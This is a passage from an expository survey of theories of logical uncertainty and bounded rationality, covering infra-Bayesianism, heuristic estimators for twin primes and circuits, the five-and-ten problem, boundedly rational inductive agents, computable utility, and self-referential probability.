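$10 × (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = $5.

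When he sees heads, the ticket becomes a bet on "odd", worth anything from $0 to $10. Tails also leaves its value anywhere in that range. If he always goes by the lowest value in his set, he will pay $4 for the ticket before the toss and sell it for a cent afterwards, however the coin lands.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, avoids this loss. It too judges a plan by its worst case over a set, but it updates the set differently. When the coin lands heads, the agent keeps a record, for each p, of what its plan would have earned on tails. If it planned to keep the ticket either way, heads contributes $5p and tails $5(1 − p), so the plan is worth $5 for every p. If it sells the ticket for a cent after heads but would have kept it after tails, the plan is worth half a cent plus $5(1 − p), which is only half a cent in the worst case. The agent therefore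 keeps the ticket. In the general theory, each member of the set pairs a measure, whose weights need not add up to 1, with a constant for the value of the plan in outcomes that have been ruled out.

Kosoy and Appel were mainly interested in agents that are too small to contain an exact model of their world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent that has to predict whether each number in a sequence is prime could use the hypothesis "even numbers above 2 are not prime", represented by the set of all probability distributions that follow this rule. The hypothesis is true even if the agent can't predict anything about odd numbers, while a single probability distribution over the answers would have to include a guess about every odd number.

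Infra-Bayesianism gives up the axiom of additivity. The bettor's worst-case value is $0 for a ticket on "odd" and $0 for a ticket on "even", though he knows that the two together will pay $10. In return, an agent that plans with a set of distributions will do at least as well, on average, as the worst case it calculated, provided that the true distribution belongs to the set. But calculating that worst case can be hard, and the basic theory doesn't limit how much computation the agent may use. The agent no longer needs a complete model of the world, but its logical ignorance still has to come from the choice of possibilities.

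### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate, without choosing a probability distribution first. They assume two things are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, studied this practice in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

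A standard example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n being prime and n + 2 being prime are independent events, both are prime about 1/(ln x)² of the time. This is about 0.5% near one million, and summing the frequencies over the numbers below one million gives about 6,247 pairs.

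But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. They are both odd half the time, rather than the quarter of the time that independence would give, so we double the estimate. Independence would also give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3. The true proportion is 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4. For each larger prime q, we similarly multiply by (1 − 2/q)/(1 − 1/q)².

| Primes included in the corrections | Latest factor | Estimated twin prime pairs below one million |
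|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| All primes | – | 8,248 |

The actual number is 8,169. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the final estimate as a general conjecture in 1923, and nobody has proved it. PA proves the exact number below one million, so a person who is coherent relative to PA must assign probability 1 to 8,169 and has no use for the estimate.

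An estimate of this kind is defeasible, which means that a further argument can overturn it. The same first step predicts about 6,247 pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the correction for 2 multiplies this estimate by 0. (The only such pair is 2 and 3.)

Christiano, Neyman and Xu look for a general algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that could estimate any mathematical quantity from a list of arguments. Given a quantity Y and arguments π, it returns an estimate G(Y|π). A sentence can be represented by a quantity Y that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. One natural requirement is that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates.

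Probabilities and expected values also have to respect inequalities. If Y can't be negative, its expected value can't be either. A heuristic estimator can meet this requirement only for inequalities whose proofs are among its arguments. Suppose it gave a non-negative estimate to every provably non-negative quantity, and let T be the truth value of any theorem. Then T − 1 and 1 − T are both provably 0, so neither could get a negative estimate. Because estimates are additive, the estimate of T would have to be exactly 1, and the estimator would be logically omniscient.

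No theorem yet guarantees that a general heuristic estimator would be accurate. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues propose that an estimator should at least be unable to predict its own errors. In the simplest case, if G(Y|π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given arguments π, then the estimate of the error Y − G(Y|π), given the same arguments, should be 0. They also consider requiring the average error over a family of problems to be 0, but find obstacles to building such an estimator in two test cases.

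Adding a correct argument can also make an estimate worse. In the twin prime example, the correction for 2 increases the error from 1,922 pairs to 4,325, and only later corrections reduce it. An adviser who wanted to mislead the estimator could supply only that correction, much as Demski's troll chose which theorems to prove.

The method also assumes that large departures from independence have reasons that somebody could find. In 2025 Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits in a way that can be undone. For a random circuit on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the outputs look random, roughly 1,000 of those inputs should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did.

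The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some patterns may have no usable explanation, and a heuristic estimator would stay wrong about them whatever arguments it received.

ARC hopes to use heuristic estimators to predict how AI systems behave in situations too rare to find by testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a very unlikely word. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity did better than ordinary random sampling but worse than a sampling method that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the word. In late 2025 Neyman described the more specific goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling, with the same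 amount of computation, by analysing a network's structure.

### Estimates that no fast method can improve

Kosoy and Appel had proposed a more precise standard in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). Like MacFie, they judge a method by its average squared error over a class of questions, and compare it only with methods that run in polynomial time. An estimator is optimal if no such method can reduce this error by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the questions get longer.

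For example, suppose someone multiplies two large random primes and shows us only the product n, and we want the probability that both primes end in the same digit. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a first answer is 1/4. But if both primes end in the same digit, n must end in 1 or 9, because 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 end in 1, 9, 9 and 1. The probability is therefore 0 if n ends in 3 or 7, and 1/2 if it ends in 1 or 9. No known fast method on an ordinary computer does much better, since we can't factor n.

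Kosoy and Appel show that being optimal amounts to passing a test that resembles a bookmaker's bets. Let f be the correct answer (1 or 0), P the estimate, and S any quantity between −1 and 1 that a fast program can calculate from the question. If P is optimal, the average of (P − f)S is close to 0 for every such S.

To see why, suppose the average is some number c that isn't 0. If we replace P with P − tS, the average squared error changes by

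−2tc + t² × (average of S²).

With t = c, this lowers the error by at least c², so P wasn't optimal.

In the example, let P be 1/4 for every n, and let S be 1 if n ends in 1 or 9 and 0 otherwise. Half of the products end in 1 or 9, so the average of PS is 1/8, while the average of fS is 1/4. The average of (P − f)S is therefore −1/8, so the estimator fails the test, but it passes once it uses the last digit of n.

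Much of ordinary probability theory still holds under this test. If P₁ and P₂ are optimal for f₁ and f₂, the average of (P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂)S is also close to 0, so P₁ + P₂ is optimal for f₁ + f₂. Two optimal estimators for the same class of questions must also agree closely on average. Kosoy and Appel also prove a version of the rule for conditional probability. But they give up the requirement that these rules hold for every individual question. An optimal estimator may give different answers to two equivalent questions if no fast program can recognise the equivalence.

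The guarantee is stronger than those of the other proposals because it compares the estimator with every other fast estimator. But it doesn't cover any particular question, and it depends on how often each question comes up. In some of Kosoy and Appel's existence theorems, the estimator also needs "advice", which is extra information that depends on the question's length but not its content. A programmer would have to find that advice before building such an estimator.

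## Can an agent choose actions and judge itself with these probabilities?

A bettor with credence 0.5 in "the googolth digit of pi is odd" still has to decide whether to bet now or calculate the digit first. If the bettor is a computer program, what it will do is also a mathematical fact, which it may be uncertain about or able to work out in advance. The program may also need to reason about its own credences, and some sentences about those credences are true only if the program doubts them.

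### When is a calculation worth its cost?

Pettigrew relies on Good's theorem that free information never makes a later decision worse in expectation, and the proof is short. Suppose someone has to choose an option and can first learn which of E₁, E₂, …, Eₖ is true, where exactly one of them is. Let U(a) be the expected utility of option a by her present credences, and U(a|Eᵢ) its expected utility once she has conditioned on Eᵢ. Then

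Σ P(Eᵢ) × max U(a|Eᵢ) ≥ max U(a),

where each maximum is taken over the options a. The left side is what she expects if she learns first and then picks the best option, and the right side is what she expects if she picks now. Whatever she learns, she can still pick the option she would have picked now, so learning can't lower her expectation. It raises it if some answer that she considers possible would give her a reason to choose differently. The difference between the two sides is the most she should pay to learn. (Pettigrew thinks Savage already knew this result in 1954, long before he asked about the digit of pi.)

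*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure payment and a ticket on a remote binary digit of pi. Suppose the sure payment is $600 and the ticket pays $1,000 if the digit is 1. At a credence of 0.5 the ticket is worth $500, so a bettor who doesn't calculate the digit takes the $600. If he calculates it first, he has an even chance of finding a 1 and collecting $1,000, and otherwise he takes the $600. His expected payoff is then $800, so the calculation is worth $200 to him, or less if his program might contain a mistake.

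| How often the calculation is right | Credence in "1" after the result 1 | Expected payment | Value of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | $800 | $200 |
| 90% of the time | 0.9 | $750 | $150 |
| 70% of the time | 0.7 | $650 | $50 |
| 60% of the time | 0.6 | $600 | Nothing |

In the last row, the result 1 makes the ticket worth exactly $600, so no result gives him a reason to change his choice.

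These figures assume that the bettor may doubt the digit. Someone coherent relative to PA has no such doubt, so the two sides of Good's inequality are equal and calculating has no value. Good's theorem therefore supports logical reasoning only for agents who aren't logically omniscient. Pettigrew can use the theorem because he applies it to personally possible worlds.

Pettigrew's version also covers people who have no credence in some of the relevant sentences. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of A and B, and no opinion about how they are related. For $4 she can buy a ticket that pays $10 if both are true. Her credences fit any probability from 0 to 1/2 for "A and B". If the probability is 0, working out whether both are true before deciding is worth nothing to her, and if it is 0.4, doing so is worth $2.40. Pettigrew says she has to do the reasoning only if it is worth its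 cost for every probability that fits her credences, so here she may refuse to spend even a cent on it. This seems too lenient, since it lets people avoid the duty to reason by having fewer opinions.

The rule is more convincing about which logical truths a person may doubt. A logic teacher can repeat a familiar derivation with almost no effort and so has no good reason to doubt its conclusion, while a beginner might reasonably spend the effort on something else. Pettigrew therefore doesn't need a general boundary between obvious and subtle logical truths, because whether a person may doubt one depends on how much effort that person would need to derive it.

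But people often don't know in advance how long a calculation will take. Filling in a truth table takes a predictable time, whereas a search for a proof may take a minute or never end. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction provides no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. Someone could try to estimate this first, but making the estimate also takes time.

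In 1971 Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes, and he discussed chess programs as an application. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) avoids the regress by looking for the program that would perform best among all those a given machine can run. The designer chooses this program in advance, so the agent doesn't have to decide how long to think about thinking. But finding the best program is generally very hard, so much of the difficulty passes to the designer.

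### Probabilities that change with calculation alone

A chess player considering a queen sacrifice at first thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. After ten minutes of analysis she raises this to 80%, although the board hasn't changed and she knew the rules from the start. In 1977 Good gave the name "dynamic probabilities" to estimates like these, which depend on how long someone has thought.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dynamic probabilities can't obey the standard axioms, because obeying them takes computation. For example, the player might give 0.6 to "the sacrifice wins" after one minute and 0.2 to "the sacrifice doesn't win" after ten. Each estimate is reasonable for the time she spent on it, but they add up to 0.8 instead of 1. She can repair this pair by raising the first estimate to 0.8. But if she has estimates for hundreds of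 related positions, she can't revise them all every time she notices something new.

*ARCHES* observes that later theories of bounded rationality, such as Halpern and Rafael Pass's 2011 theory, still call for ordinary probability for the results of unfinished computations. This is defensible if the agent needs credences in only a few sentences at a time. The player can make her credences in "wins" and "doesn't win" coherent just before she moves, as Gaifman's local algebras require, and then use Good's theorem to decide whether to keep thinking. Her dynamic probabilities are a problem mainly for the idea that one coherent function describes all her opinions before, during and after the analysis.

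### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It is deterministic, so PA can prove or refute "the program takes the $10" with a proof that traces the program's steps. If the program takes the $5, PA proves that it doesn't take the $10. PA then also proves both "if the program takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true in classical logic.

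This can lead a program to take the smaller note without making any logical mistake. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose the program begins by searching for a proof of S and, if it finds one, takes the $5, since S seems to show that the $5 is better. PA can describe this program, and can reason as follows:

1. If S has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
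2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever PA proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. So S has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. S is true, but it isn't a good answer to the question of what would happen if the program took the $10.

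Replacing the conditional with a conditional probability is an obvious remedy, but it can fail too. The program would compare its expected payment given that it takes the $10 with its expected payment given that it takes the $5. If it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, calculating the first expectation requires dividing by 0. If it assigns a positive probability close to 0, the expectation is defined but may be badly wrong.

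A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 LessWrong post, gave an example in which an agent is unsure whether a sentence G is true. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays $5. The agent's credence in G is 0.1, so A's expected payoff seems to be $9. But suppose the agent assigns a probability of only 0.001 to taking A, and 0.0008 to both taking A and G being true. Given that it takes A, the probability of G is then 0.8, and A's expected payoff is only $2. The agent therefore takes B, just as it expected to. Its credences can be coherent because it is so unlikely to take A that those cases hardly affect its overall credence in G.

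Conditional probabilities of this kind are also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a logical inductor prices "I take the $10" at 0.1 cents. Since taking the $10 means getting $10, it should price "I take the $10 and get $10" at 0.1 cents too. If it prices that sentence at 0.02 cents instead, the error is less than a tenth of a cent, but the expected payment given that the agent takes the $10 falls from $10 to $2. Traders have little reason to correct the error, because if the agent always takes the $5, a ticket on either sentence ends up worth nothing.

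An agent can learn more about its options by occasionally trying each of them at random. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomising would repair a decision theory based on logical inductors, but they don't think rationality should require it. The results of a random trial may differ from those of a deliberate choice, particularly if other people respond to the agent's reasons. Trying every option would also mean sometimes taking disastrous actions, such as driving off a bridge.

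### Learning whose promises to trust

Requiring an agent to know the value of each option can even be contradictory. In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know every logical truth and always pick the better option here. If it picks the safe option, the risky one would have paid 1. If it picks the risky option, it gets 0 when the safe one would have paid 1/2.

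Their own theory doesn't assign a value to options that the agent doesn't take. It concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

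- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests falls further and further below the total that the hypothesis promised.

The second condition prevents the agent from ignoring good advice, and the first prevents it from satisfying the second by always estimating a reward of 1.

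Suppose an agent faces a series of choices between a ticket on a binary digit of pi, at position 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a sure payment x that changes from one choice to the next. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x every time. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimate has to approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must also earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, except in a share of the choices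 that shrinks toward zero.

The same reasoning solves the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 note and promises $10 (rescaled to fit between 0 and 1) is always right, so the agent has to learn to take the $10. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 yields 0 in every test, while one that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 is always right. The agent therefore learns to take the safe option almost every time, without having to work out what reward the risky option would have given.

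Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Before each decision, every hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward run out of money, but each also receives an allowance, which lets it bid again. For example, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over time this adds up to an unlimited amount for every hypothesis, so none is excluded forever. But the allowances for all hypotheses total only about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimate of its reward in those rounds to at most about 0.012 per round.

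An agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers, whereas a logical inductor needs much more time than its traders. The agent also doesn't need a credence in every sentence of arithmetic. But the theory doesn't require the agent's estimates to be coherent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they can add that requirement.

The theory predicts less when two of these agents play against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time. This can happen if both agents always test defection in the same rounds, because each then finds that defecting brings a low reward. But the theorem covers almost any outcome that gives both players more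 than they could guarantee for themselves, so it doesn't predict which one they will reach.

As with logical induction, the theory doesn't specify how to make any single bet. Oesterheld and colleagues say that in practice we couldn't use any theory to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and that their agent need not start out betting at even odds on binary digits of pi. The agent also considers only the reward for the current decision. An agent in the real world could make a choice during one of its tests that ruins all its later ones, and the theory doesn't require it to avoid such choices.

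### Can a program calculate what it wants?

Expected utility needs utilities as well as probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences among gambles determine its utilities if they meet three conditions:

- The agent can rank all gambles, with ties allowed, and its ranking is transitive.
- If it likes Q at least as much as P, it likes a coin toss between Q and R at least as much as the same toss between P and R, however biased the coin.
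- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another.

Then there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. But the theorem only shows that u exists and doesn't give a general way to calculate it.

*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2025) fills this gap for agents whose preferences a program can list. A gamble is simple if it has finitely many outcomes, all from a fixed list, and its probabilities are fractions. Lopez-Wild assumes that for every simple gamble, one program can list the gambles the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list the gambles the agent likes strictly less. (The exact definition uses collections of nearby gambles, since there are too many gambles to list one by one.) If the preferences also vary continuously and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions,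 u is computable.

Suppose receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and a trip to Japan has a utility of 1. To find the utility of a new bicycle, we compare it with lottery tickets for the trip. If the agent prefers the bicycle to a 61% chance of the trip, but prefers a 62% chance to the bicycle, the bicycle's utility is between 0.61 and 0.62. We then try 61.5%, and so on. Each comparison may take a long time, because we must wait for the gamble to appear on a list. If the agent is exactly indifferent between two gambles, neither ever appears on the other's list, so no program can confirm the tie in this way. But we can approximate the utility as closely as we like by using chances slightly above and below it.

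Lopez-Wild's theorem shows that computing the utilities isn't an obstacle, at least if we ignore running time. But it covers only gambles with known chances, such as lottery tickets and dice. A bet on a digit of pi has no known chance other than the 0 or 1 that arithmetic gives it. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem that derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences, and Lopez-Wild leaves open whether Savage's theorem has a computable version. Such a version couldn't give an agent coherent credences over all of arithmetic, because Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel proved that no computable function can assign them.

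### A sentence about its own probability

An agent that considers rewriting its own program has to decide whether to trust the new version's conclusions. If it relies on mathematical proof, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, because a consistent system like PA can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only about weaker systems, so an agent that required such a proof would have to make each successor weaker than itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an attempt by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász to avoid this by using probabilities instead of proofs.

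A probabilistic version of the liar paradox arises when an agent can reason about its own credences. Suppose the agent's language contains a symbol for its own credence function P. We can then construct a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2", using the same technique that lets a program refer to its own text. Suppose also that the agent knows its own credences exactly, so that if P(G) lies in a given range, the agent is certain that it does.

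- If P(G) is less than 1/2, the agent is certain that it is less than 1/2. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is at least 1/2, the agent is certain that it is at least 1/2. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory. *Walkthrough of definability of truth*, a LessWrong explanation of the result, uses a similar sentence to show that no coherent credence function can describe itself exactly. This argument applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power, whereas the program K, which printed the opposite of what an agent expected, showed only that a computable agent must sometimes be wrong. Allowing the agent some logical ignorance doesn't help either, because the argument takes only a few steps, which the agent could easily follow.

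Christiano and colleagues kept coherence and gave up a very small part of the agent's self-knowledge. They required that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1,

where φ can be any sentence, including one about P. The range now excludes its endpoints. P(G) still can't be above or below 1/2, by the same argument as before, but it can be exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it has only a credence of 1/2 that P(G) is less than 1/2. It can describe its credences to any precision, as long as it doesn't try to describe them exactly.

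To show that such a function exists, Christiano and colleagues consider, for each coherent function P, the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". A fixed-point theorem, which generalises the one used to find the prices in logical induction, then shows that some P belongs to its own set. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), this is a kind of loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities even though it can't define its own truth.

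This self-knowledge conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For each whole number n above 0, the agent is certain that P(G) is greater than 1/2 − 1/n. The general law that this holds for every n is equivalent to P(G) being at least 1/2, and the agent's credence in that is only 1/2. The agent therefore has to give weight to structures with extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones, in which P(G) is below 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should give such structures no weight has to reject this solution to the paradox.

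The result also leaves the original problem unsolved. The proof doesn't show how to calculate P, and no program could calculate it if it is coherent over arithmetic. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says that nobody had yet worked out how an agent would use P to choose a successor. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that although P satisfies the approximate principle, it can't assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of that principle stated in its own language. An agent could therefore know nearly everything about each of its credences and still be unable to endorse the rule that connects them.

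*How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, not a single value. It also argues for stating principles of self-knowledge with a truth predicate, so that the agent is certain that "P(φ) is 0.7" is true only when that sentence has a definite truth value in the theory. These principles then no longer lead to a contradiction, but the agent has no definite credence in sentences like G.

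### How logical inductors reason about themselves

Logical inductors deal with the paradox one day at a time. Let Gₙ be the sentence "the price of Gₙ on day n is less than 50 cents". If the inductor prices Gₙ at 40 cents, Gₙ is true and a trader who bought a ticket gains 60 cents. If it prices Gₙ at 60 cents, Gₙ is false and a trader who sold one gains 60 cents. Traders can repeat this every day, so the price of Gₙ on day n has to approach 50 cents as n grows.

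When the price is very close to 50 cents, traders can no longer profit, because their orders may change only gradually with the price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks for the person's credence in the claim "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." The claim becomes false if their credence rises to 80% or more, and true if it falls below that. Their credence ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scanner will show.

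The reasoner's uncertainty about Gₙ is therefore uncertainty about the last decimals of its own price. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' solution, this one needs only ordinary numbers. Each Gₙ is either true or false, and someone can find out which by running the reasoner's program and looking at the price. If the proportion of true sentences in the series converges, the calibration theorem implies that it converges to one half.

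The reasoner does better on most other sentences about its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences that a fast program can list. They prove that if the price of the nth sentence on day n always lies well inside a certain range, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that the price is in that range.

"Logical Induction" also proves a theorem about trust in later credences. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its price for a sentence will be above 80 cents on some later day, its credence in that sentence under that supposition approaches at least 80%. It treats its later credences as better informed, much as a person might defer to what they will think after another month of work. It doesn't need to prove that those credences will be right, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But this trust result only covers the same program with more time to think, so an agent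 that wants to replace itself with a different program has to find out separately whether that program deserves the same trust.
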